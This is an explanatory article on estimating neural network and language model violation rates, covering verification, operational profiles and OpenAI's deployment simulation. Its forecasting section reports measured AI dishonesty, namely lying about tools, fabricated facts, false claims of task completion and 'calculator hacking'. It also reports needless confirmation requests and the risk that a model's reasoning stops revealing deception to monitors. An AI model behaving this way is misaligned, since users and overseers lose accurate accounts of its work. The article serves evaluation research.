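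Counting points on a grid instead of measuring volumes still gives a rate that depends on how the points are spaced. Marzari and colleagues suggest a grid as fine as the machine's decimal digits allow. Its steps are equal in metres, so it gives 1% for the first robot. But most neural networks run on floating-point numbers, which lie closer together near zero. About 51% of the standard floating-point numbers between 0.01 and 100 are below 1, so counting every input the computer can represent gives a rate of about 51% for the same robot.

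The rate also depends on the limits of the precondition. If the manufacturer replaces the sensor with one that reaches 1,000 metres, the first robot's rate in metres falls from 1% to 0.1%. The robot is no safer, because the new sensor only adds distant obstacles that were never a problem to the inputs being counted.

### Prompts made of random tokens

The problem is more extreme for text because there are so many possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^50, or 10^250, possible prompts of 50 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. If about 32 tokens could sensibly come next at each point in a sensible prompt, then about 32^50, or 10^75, of these prompts are sensible, which is a share of roughly 10^−175.

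A model that gave a harmful answer to every sensible prompt and refused all gibberish would therefore have a volume-based rate of about 10^−175. A model that answered every sensible prompt perfectly but produced forbidden text in response to gibberish would have a rate of almost 100%. Any buyer would want the second model, even though its volume-based rate is far worse.

The figure of 32 is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if 10,000 continuations were sensible at every step, a tenth of the vocabulary, only 10^−50 of all prompts would be sensible. A tester who sampled prompts uniformly would in practice never see a sensible one.

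### A tiny region can be close to everything

In spaces with many dimensions, a small volume-based rate does not mean that failures are far from ordinary inputs, even though that inference works for a square.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. If each number is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the point's distance from the centre is almost always close to the square root of 150,528, which is about 388.

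Suppose a network fails on every input beyond a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. Whether a point fails depends only on its position along the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and that position also follows a standard Gaussian. For a failure probability of one in a million, the boundary must lie 4.75 from the centre. A typical point is near 0 in that direction, so it is only about 4.75 from failure, or 1.2% of its distance from the centre. If the change is spread evenly over the image, each number has to move by about an eightieth of its standard deviation.

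The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all points lie within 4.75 of any failure region with a probability of one in a million, whatever its shape. Reducing the probability to one in a trillion moves the boundary of a half-space only from 4.75 to 7.03.

A classifier can have a tiny volume-based violation rate even when almost every input is a small change away from a failure. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in an image is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Their average is then almost exactly 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0007. A classifier that failed whenever the average brightness exceeded 0.5035 would have a volume-based rate of about one in a million. But screens and cameras usually divide brightness into 255 steps, and brightening every pixel of a typical image from this distribution by one step would make the classifier fail. These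 nearby failures matter if someone is looking for them or if the sensors are noisy.

### What equal weighting is good for

These examples are evidence against using volume-based rates as forecasts, but the rates have other uses. The case for them is strongest when the input space is small, has physical limits, and has no record of use. For example, the ACAS Xu networks take five measurements, each with a known range. Before anyone has flown with a new version, its engineers have no deployment distribution to sample from, and a uniform search gives every part of the range equal weight.

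An engineer can check how much the choice of scale matters by computing the rate on more than one. For the warehouse controller, weighting speed and light uniformly gives a violation rate of 4.2%. A vehicle's stopping distance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so squared speed is an equally natural scale, and it gives 6.9%. Weighting light uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1, like the stops on a camera, gives 30%. The choice of scale matters little for speed but a lot for light, so any forecast needs data on how dark the warehouse gets.

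Ranking is sound in one situation, when every input that causes a violation in network A also causes one in network B. A's violation rate is then no higher than B's under any distribution. Comparing the volumes of the unsafe regions can't establish this alone, but comparing maps of those regions, like the ones from ε-ProVe, can give evidence for it. The condition may often fail, even for two versions of the same network. Corsi and colleagues found that unsafe regions can "move" unpredictably during training, so a later version with a smaller unsafe region may still fail on inputs that the earlier version handled safely.

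Engineers can also use the volume-based rate to guide training, by penalising a network for its unsafe volume or by adding violating inputs to its training data. In a 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari applies verification both during and after training, mainly for robot navigation and medical procedures. A rate used to guide training doesn't have to match the probability of an accident, as long as it falls when the network gets better. The risk is that training removes large unsafe regions that the system will never encounter and leaves a small one that it encounters often.

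An exact violation rate of 0% is a worst-case guarantee, so it is meaningful without weighting the inputs. If a continuous network such as the warehouse controller fails at some input, it also fails at all inputs close enough to it, so its unsafe region has some volume and its rate is above 0%. In Corsi and colleagues' grid world, whose safety rules cover every possible collision, an agent with a rate of 0% cannot collide.

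### Restricting verification to likely inputs

Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that correctness should depend on the input distribution. They write that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it is fragile only at "very unlikely inputs". To apply this idea, a verifier needs a description of the likely inputs. Nobody can write one by hand for photographs, so researchers have trained a second neural network to supply it.

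*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) presented the first method of this kind. The method trains a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (the latent values) and a decoder network that turns such a list back into an image. It then attaches the decoder to the front of the network under test. The verifier searches over latent values instead of pixels, so every counterexample is an image that the decoder can produce.

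They tested the method on a classifier of clothing photographs with rules such as "if the image is classified as a sneaker, 'sandal' must rank above 'shirt'". Without the decoder, counterexamples from four attack programs looked like random noise, and those from three verifiers showed little more than blocks of similar pixels. With the decoder, most looked somewhat like clothes. The tools also found fewer counterexamples with the decoder, and one attack program's total fell from 74 to 56 in 100 runs.

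One of the verifiers, nnenum, produced proofs in 25 of its 100 runs with the decoder attached, although Toledo and colleagues had not expected most of the rules to hold for every possible image. But they had to keep the decoder very small so that the verifiers could process it, and it had only two latent values, while the images have 784 pixels. The proofs therefore cover only a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space, and a real photograph will almost never lie exactly on that surface. Toledo and colleagues say further studies must show that the generative model is faithful before anyone relies on such proofs.

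*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) replaces the autoencoder with a flow model, a network that turns random numbers into images and can also run backwards, which makes it possible to compute each image's probability under the model. The flow stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so the densest region of the random numbers becomes the densest region of the images. "The most typical 1% of images" can then be described with a few linear conditions that a verifier accepts.

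One test of VeriFlow used small images of handwritten digits and the rule that a classifier must be confident whenever it reports a 7 or an 8. The counterexamples were noise without the flow model, but they looked like digits when the search was restricted to the most typical 1% of images.

### What a learned model can support

These methods replace the uniform measure with an assumption that the learned model is right, and the results depend heavily on which model the engineer chooses. Toledo and colleagues also tested a network that steers a drone from camera images, using ten rules about when it may turn sharply. For the same network, an attack program found violations of all ten rules when it could use any image, six when the images had to come from an autoencoder, and two when they had to come from another kind of generator. The generator that allowed the fewest violations may have been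 the most realistic, or it may have been unable to produce the images that cause violations.

Realism is also hard to measure. Toledo and colleagues scored each counterexample by how well a larger autoencoder could reproduce it. Counterexamples from the clothing experiment often scored higher than the median real photograph, so the score measures how easily an autoencoder can reproduce an image rather than how realistic the image is.

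Abu Zaid and colleagues also found that the points a verifier returned often produced unrealistic images, even within the set that was supposed to contain the most typical 1% of images. A verifier does not weight the inputs in its search set by likelihood, and current verifiers tend to return extreme points. Changing the flow model's starting distribution reduced the problem, but they describe calibrating these regions as an open challenge.

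Which inputs count as the densest 1% also depends on scale. Density is probability per unit of volume, so an engineer who switches from distances to their logarithms can get a different set of inputs, even though both sets contain 1% of the probability.

The 2026 version of VeriFlow, by Abu Zaid and colleagues, adds statistical checks on the learned model. For the digit 0, the model's regions contained about the right share of real images, but a second test failed, which suggests that the regions also contain unrealistic images. For a proof, including unrealistic images is better than leaving out real ones, since the proof then covers more than it needs to. Abu Zaid and colleagues also adjust each region so that it contains the stated share of a held-out set of real images. A successful proof covers those images and infinitely many variants of them.

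Such a proof does limit the violation rate. If no input in a set S causes a violation, and inputs in service fall in S with probability at least q, then

R(D) ≤ 1 − q.

For the most typical 1% of images, q is 0.01, so a successful proof would show only that the violation rate is at most 99%. The published experiments do not prove even that. In the 2026 version, the verifier behaved erratically when handling several networks at once, and Abu Zaid and colleagues had to shrink the search to a box that held less than 1% of the region they had intended to cover. Proving a violation rate of at most one in a million would require S to contain 99.9999% of the inputs the system will meet. Most of the difficulty would then come from the rare inputs, about which the training data contain the least information.

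*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) similarly concludes that testing with learned distributions, a related practice, finds more meaningful faults but gives no deterministic guarantee.

The bound also requires q to describe the inputs in service, but the learned model describes its training data. Suppose an engineer trains such a model on records from the partly lit warehouse, where the lights are on 90% of the time. The most typical 90% of inputs are then the fully lit ones, and a verifier can prove that the controller never fails on them. The proof implies a violation rate of at most 10%, and the true rate is 5%. If the owner later turns the lights off for good, the proof still holds for lit inputs, but q falls to 0 and the violation rate rises to 50%.

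## Estimating how often a system fails in real use

Engineers can forecast a deployment-weighted rate before release by measuring how often the system fails on each kind of input and predicting how common each kind will be in real use. They have to predict the mix of inputs because nobody has used the new system yet, and they usually do so from records of an older one.

### The operational profile

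Software engineers worked on this problem long before anyone had to forecast a chatbot's behaviour. John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs, introduced the operational profile with two co-authors in 1987. Musa (1996) explains in *The Operational Profile* that they wanted to describe how people use a program, so that testing could be as realistic as possible and reliability figures would reflect that realism.

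An operational profile lists the operations a system performs and the probability of each. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a StickyMinds article for software testers, Musa describes an AT&T service that forwards phone calls. The testers assigned 85 of their 500 test cases to fax calls because those made up 17% of use. Musa says usage figures are usually easier to find than engineers expect, since a previous release or the product's business plan often contains them. Within an operation, though, testers choose among the variants, such as different kinds of fax call, with equal probability.

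The main reason to test inputs in proportion to their use is that the measured failure rate then applies to real use. Strigini and Littlewood (1997) explain in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, that if each input is as likely in testing as in service, the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in service.

Such testing also tends to find the most troublesome faults first. Strigini and Littlewood cite a 1984 study by E. N. Adams, who found that about 30% of the faults in the systems he examined would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing all of those faults would hardly make the software more reliable. Musa reported that in one AT&T telephone system, 20% of the operations made up 90% of use and 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures. Customers reported a tenth as many problems as with the previous major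 release, although AT&T had adopted other quality measures at the same time.

Hunting for bugs can still improve a program more than testing it on inputs typical of real use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared the two approaches mathematically and found that either can leave the software more reliable, depending on the case. But bug-hunting gives no defensible estimate of how reliable the software is afterward. Strigini and Littlewood therefore advise leaving hand-picked cases out when estimating a failure rate. OpenAI's difficult prompts are bug-hunting tests in this sense.

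A wrong profile can ruin the estimate, and it is easy to get each input's distribution right but ignore how the inputs are related. For example, the 5% rate for the warehouse that is dark a tenth of the time assumes that the vehicle's speed is unrelated to the light. If the vehicle drives fastest in the dark, every input in the dark is a violation and the rate is 10%. If it drives slowest in the dark, the rate is 0%. Speed and light, recorded separately, have the same distributions in all three cases.

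Profiles also go out of date. Strigini and Littlewood warn that people use new features in ways the designers did not foresee, and that adding a feature can change how often they use the old ones. Machinery is easier to predict than people, because engineers often understand a physical plant well enough to simulate it. When users differ a lot, a profile of the average user may not match any real user, so the failure rate for any one person can be far from the published figure.

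### Adding up the cells

If a system has several modes of use, its overall failure rate is the average of the rates in each mode, weighted by the share of use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, applied the same arithmetic to neural networks by cutting the input space into small cells. If cell i receives a share wᵢ of the inputs and the network fails on a fraction fᵢ of the inputs in it, then

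R(D) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ.

As an example with three cells, suppose the warehouse lights can be off, dim or fully on, with sensor readings of 0, 0.1 and 1, and speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at each setting. The controller fails above speed 0.5 when the lights are off, above 0.8 when they are dim, and never when they are fully on.

| Lights | Share of use | Failure rate in the cell | Product |
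|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Dim | 15% | 20% | 3.0% |
| Fully on | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| All inputs | 100% | | 5.5% |

Weighting the cells equally would give 23.3%. If the owner later cuts the lighting bill and this changes the shares to 20%, 30% and 50%, the rate rises to 16%. The engineer can calculate this without another test.

Real inputs do not arrive sorted into cells, so Zhao and colleagues had to estimate both columns. Their main example was a network that classifies points in a square, with the two classes standing for something like red and green traffic lights. They took these steps:

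1. They found the smallest distance between any two data points with different correct labels, which was 0.004013, and made the cells slightly narrower than that. Each of the resulting 62,500 cells should then have only one correct label.
2. They estimated each cell's share of use by placing a smooth bump over every recorded data point and adding up the bumps, a technique called kernel density estimation.
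3. They ran the network on random inputs from each cell and counted the errors.
4. They multiplied each cell's error rate by its share of use and added up the products.

The weighted error rate was 0.49%, compared with 0.30% when every cell counted equally. Weighting raised the rate because most errors lay near the border between the two classes, which ran through the part of the square where inputs were most common. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, weighting lowered the estimate from 10.7% to 3.7%.

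A weakness of these estimates is that they can fall well below the error rate measured on test data. Zhao and colleagues assumed that their data came from the operational profile, so the network's error rate on held-out test data should estimate the same quantity as the weighted sum. For the points in the square, the test error was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted estimate. On a second set of points with sparse data, the test error was 8.0% and the weighted estimate was 0.8%. On a third set with dense data, the two were much closer, at 0.79% and 0.52%.

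One likely cause is that the method treats the network's own majority answer as correct in cells that contain no data, so a network that is consistently wrong in such a cell is scored as making no errors there. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which fits the pattern in the results.

The number of cells is a bigger obstacle. Cutting the range of each pixel in half would divide the space of 784-pixel images into 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. Zhao and colleagues used an autoencoder to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the cells with the largest shares of use. They suggest covering, for example, 99% of use and assuming the system always fails in the remaining 1%. This is cautious, but it keeps the estimated failure rate at 1% or higher, which is too high for most safety claims.

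A companion paper, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), leaves out attackers because it is hard to describe their behaviour as a distribution over inputs. Testing by operational profile was then still rare in machine learning. When Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the cell method and tried it on underwater and ground vehicles in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, they knew of only two other recent works that took the profile into account.

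### Replaying recent conversations

Nobody can divide all possible conversations into categories and assign each a probability. But Strigini and Littlewood also described a method that doesn't require listing probabilities. Testers can draw inputs from a process that already produces them in the right proportions, such as recordings of past use. A company with a popular chatbot has many recorded conversations to draw from.

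Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses them. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next response.
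3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the list of categories and the judge's instructions, then count the violations in each category. The share of responses that break the rule is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The forecast is the new model's violation rate on conversations people had with the old model, but it is meant to predict the rate in the new model's own conversations. The two rates can differ because people may ask a new model for different things. The conversation openings also contain the old model's replies, and the simulation stops after one response, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but saw no meaningful improvement.

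They tested the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI first automatically removed information that could identify users. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 categories of violation. Eleven concerned forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. For these nine, the judge could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

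The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, when the model was already in use, but did not look at the measured rates until the following day. The published forecasts for GPT-5.4 were therefore made without seeing the measured rates, but not entirely before release.

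### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used the difficult prompts from OpenAI's system cards, and the other used the previous model's violation rates as estimates for the new model.

A developer may first want to know whether a kind of violation will become more or less common. Scores on difficult prompts were available for nine categories over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

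Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions were in the extremism category. No model had failed any of the difficult extremism prompts, so this test predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The extremism misses still matter, because a test that every model passes can't show which way the real rate is moving. But this one category accounts for part of the overall gap between the methods, 92% against 54%.

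The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

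That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some violations are a hundred times as common as others and their ranking by frequency stays roughly the same from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

The formal test gave a similar result. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of violations they later counted. The simulation did better than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would compare at least this well by chance about two times in three. So there is no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall than assuming no change.

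The p-value had been 0.20 until the team found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This error had made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was. The simulation did forecast rates better than difficult prompts did (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmed because they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

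A few categories show how mixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were. The rates are violations per 100,000 of the model's responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
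| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, even though the rate had more than tripled and nobody could have learned that from GPT-5.2's record. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on the simulation would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

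Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did best where rates changed most. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about the large changes, but no one can tell before release which categories will change that much.

A developer can see in advance which categories have a forecast that differs from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, there were eight such categories, and the forecast was closer to the true rate than the old rate was in four of them. A forecast of a large change was therefore a good reason to investigate, but the forecast rate was not reliable.

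The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only limited testing. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught it before release. It was the only new misbehaviour they know of in these releases, and it was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. If the audit detects every problem that occurs at least ten times in the sample, it is unlikely to have missed one with a rate above about 3 in 100,000, because a problem at that rate would have occurred about 20 times.

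All these comparisons use the same judge before and after release, so they can't reveal the judge's errors. If the judge misses half of all harassment both times, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are half the true rate. The judge also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and it will miss them if future models' reasoning stops showing their intentions.

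### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation isn't faithful to the real product or because the mix of conversations has changed. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations as well as from GPT-5.2's. Its own openings have the right mix, so any remaining difference between the forecast and the measured rate must come from the simulated environment or from chance.

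Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20 of every 100,000 responses in real use. The simulation gives 10 with the model's own openings and 15 with the older ones. The simulated environment has halved the rate from 20 to 10, and the older mix of conversations has raised it from 10 to 15. These two errors partly cancel, as some did in the real data, so the forecast of 15 is only a quarter too low.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, and OpenAI considers the finding good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what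 users will do.

That optimism is reasonable for a release much like the last one. The changed mix caused a small error between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but they came out only about three months apart and people used them in similar ways. The error might be larger for a model that does something new, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming their results would carry over.

Even a single model's rate changes while it is in service. Williams and colleagues tracked rates week by week and found that the typical variation during one model's time in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions or other settings after release. Williams and colleagues had sampled openings from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think using only the most recent weeks might have been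 better.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

Errors in the environment are a bigger problem for agents, which act through tools instead of only writing answers. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. To replay the task exactly, the developer would have to restore every file and outside service to its earlier state, which is often impossible. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be easier, but the model could then cause the damage the test was supposed to predict.

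Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. They tested the approach on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and gave the simulator several aids:

- a record of the original task, so that it could repeat the real result when the agent issued the same command;
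- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- access to network services that let it read data but not change anything.

To check realism, they showed another model the real and simulated endings of a task and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

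That result shows that one model couldn't tell the versions apart, but a simulation could look realistic and still give the wrong violation rate. A more direct check was to run GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks. The simulated rates of misbehaviour agreed with the real ones, though OpenAI says they were only "just about" within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues do not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's real rates.

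The record of the original task is less useful when the new agent acts very differently from the old one, because the simulator has to generate more of what the agent sees without the record to draw on. This is likely to happen more often with a much more capable agent.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the company that runs a chatbot has its private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat these forecasts. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in return for permission to publish the conversations without names. Williams and colleagues generated a new final response to each of 100,000 of these conversations for GPT-5.1, and did the same for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They then compared the violation rates with those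 in real use.

Estimates based on WildChat had a mean error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent private traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of comparisons, when guessing would be right half the time. They can distinguish common problems from rare ones, but they are weak evidence for choosing between two similar models.

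Outside testers usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the judge, the mean error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although that difference could be due to chance.

WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, since its conversations came from ChatGPT users. An auditor who used it to compare companies would be testing every company's models on requests from OpenAI's users. WildChat's success with chat also doesn't show that old public data would work for agents, which Williams and colleagues say needs a separate test.

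### What the sample leaves out

The main forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. They also excluded OpenAI's employees, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

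In the cell method, each exclusion is a cell with an unknown failure rate. Suppose the sampled traffic makes up 60% of all use and has 20 violations per 100,000 responses. If the other 40% has the same rate, the overall rate is also 20. If it has 100 violations per 100,000, the overall rate is 52, and 40 of those 52 violations come from traffic that even a perfect forecast for the sampled part would leave out. It's reasonable to expect the rates to differ, because files give a model more material to misreport, and people may prefer a Temporary Chat for a request they don't want on record.

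People also use a more capable model in ways that do not appear in any past conversation. If people start trusting a new model to manage their investments because it is the first one good enough to do so, the openings of old conversations will contain few such requests. Sampling more old traffic would not help, because even last week's traffic comes from people who were using the old model. Williams and colleagues note that new tools, world events and seasonal habits can also change the mix of uses.

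A simulation can miss rare failures because it includes too few conversations. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. A service that handled a hundred million conversations a day would have about ten such failures a day. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one violation in 200,000 messages and continues to use adversarial tests for anything rarer.

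## How many tests a low failure rate needs

A system that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero, because the tests may have missed its failures by chance. The number of tests limits how high that rate could plausibly be. Calculating this limit assumes that testers draw every input from the distribution D they care about and that the tests are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds for another.

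### When every test passes

If the violation rate is r, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − r)^n. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so 100 passes are weak evidence against a rate of 1%. A system that fails 3% of the time has only a 4.8% chance of doing so.

By convention, testers rule out every rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − r)^n equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound

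r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The bound has 95% confidence because, if the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of such test runs would include a failure.

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a day at that rate, with 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2.95 million |
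| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 100 |

The last column is the rate multiplied by the number of conversations. For a service of this size, even a rate of one in a million means about 100 violations a day. To show with the same confidence that the service averages less than one a day, its developer would need 300 million tests without a violation, or three days' worth of traffic.

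A good system can also fail at least once in a long run of tests. If the true failure rate is one in a million, the chance of passing 3 million tests in a row is 5%. Even a system ten times safer would fail at least once in about a quarter of such runs.

### When some tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the best estimate of the rate is k/n, and the usual range around it is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would. If the whole set of n tests were repeated many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

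For 10 failures in 10,000 tests, the estimate is 0.1% and the interval runs from 0.048% to 0.184%. The upper end is nearly four times the lower end, and for rare failures this ratio depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Ten failures in 10 million tests would give a much lower rate but about the same ratio. With 100 failures, the upper end is only about 1.5 times the lower end.

### What the counts are counts of

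*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compares language models by multiplying their failure rates by query volume. The method borrows from electronics, where engineers stress components so that faults show up sooner. Broadwater gives a model the same prompt many times, sometimes with more randomness in its choice of words. Two small models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, answered each of 90 prompts 100 times, and another language model judged the answers. The table gives the expected failures per 100,000 queries under three definitions of failure.

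| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also answers that don't explicitly refuse a harmful request | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Broadwater warns that such counts depend on the definition of failure, and here the choice of definition changes Gemma's disadvantage from 2.5-fold to 11.4-fold. Gemma often answered without an explicit refusal, while GPT-OSS produced gibberish about 6% of the time. The judge's instructions counted a missing refusal as a failure even when the answer was safe and ethical, so the first row suits a reader who cares only about harm.

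The counts also apply only to queries drawn from those 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and not to ordinary traffic.

Repeating a prompt makes the average score more precise without changing its expected value. Broadwater argues that repetition exposes risks that ordinary benchmarks miss, because the two models had nearly equal safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989, when they answered each prompt only three times. But under the published scoring rules, Gemma's 100 answers per prompt imply a score of about 0.88, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between that and its three-answer score. The two tests probably differed in something besides the number of answers, perhaps in how the judge scored them. Repetition is still useful for measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, because a single answer isn't enough to estimate it.

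### Tests that resemble one another

Suppose all 9,000 of a model's answers had been safe. Dividing 3 by 9,000 gives an upper bound of 0.033% on the failure rate, but this treats the answers as independent tests. If the model always gives the same kind of answer to the same prompt, asking it 100 times provides no more information than asking once. The 9,000 answers then count as only 90 independent tests, one per prompt, and the upper bound for new prompts from the same source is 3.3%, a hundred times higher.

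Most cases fall between these extremes. If a tester asks each prompt m times, n answers carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With 100 answers per prompt and a correlation of only 0.1, the 9,000 answers are worth about 826.

Tests can also be similar because they are rewordings of one template or come from the same conversation. Broadwater adds that server conditions could affect many answers at once, and warns that uncertainty estimates that assume independence may be too optimistic. A tester who wants to know about new prompts should therefore use the available tests to try more prompts rather than repeat the same ones.

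### When the judge errs more often than the system

Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in one answer in 100,000, and the judge catches every violation but also wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000. In a million answers, the judge flags the 10 violations and about 1,000 acceptable answers, so about 99% of its flags are false. The measured rate is 0.101%, roughly a hundred times the true rate.

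A chatbot that never broke the rule would have almost the same measured rate, 0.1%, because the judge wrongly flags that share of its answers. More tests of this kind don't solve the problem, since the share is the same for a billion answers as for a million.

In principle, the tester can correct for the judge's mistakes. If the judge catches a share s of violations and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable answers, the measured rate m equals s·r + f·(1 − r), so

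r = (m − f) / (s − f).

But the tester must know f precisely. If f could be between 0.09% and 0.11%, the true rate in this example could be between zero and 0.011%, eleven times its actual value. Measuring f that precisely requires people to check a huge number of answers. Broadwater reviewed 100 randomly chosen labels by hand. Even if all 100 were correct, the judge could still be wrong up to 3% of the time, by the same zero-failure bound.

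It usually takes less work for people to review only the flagged answers, about 1,010 in every million here. This removes the false flags but doesn't recover violations the judge missed. If the judge misses half of all violations, 3 million answers without a confirmed violation support a bound of two in a million instead of one in a million.

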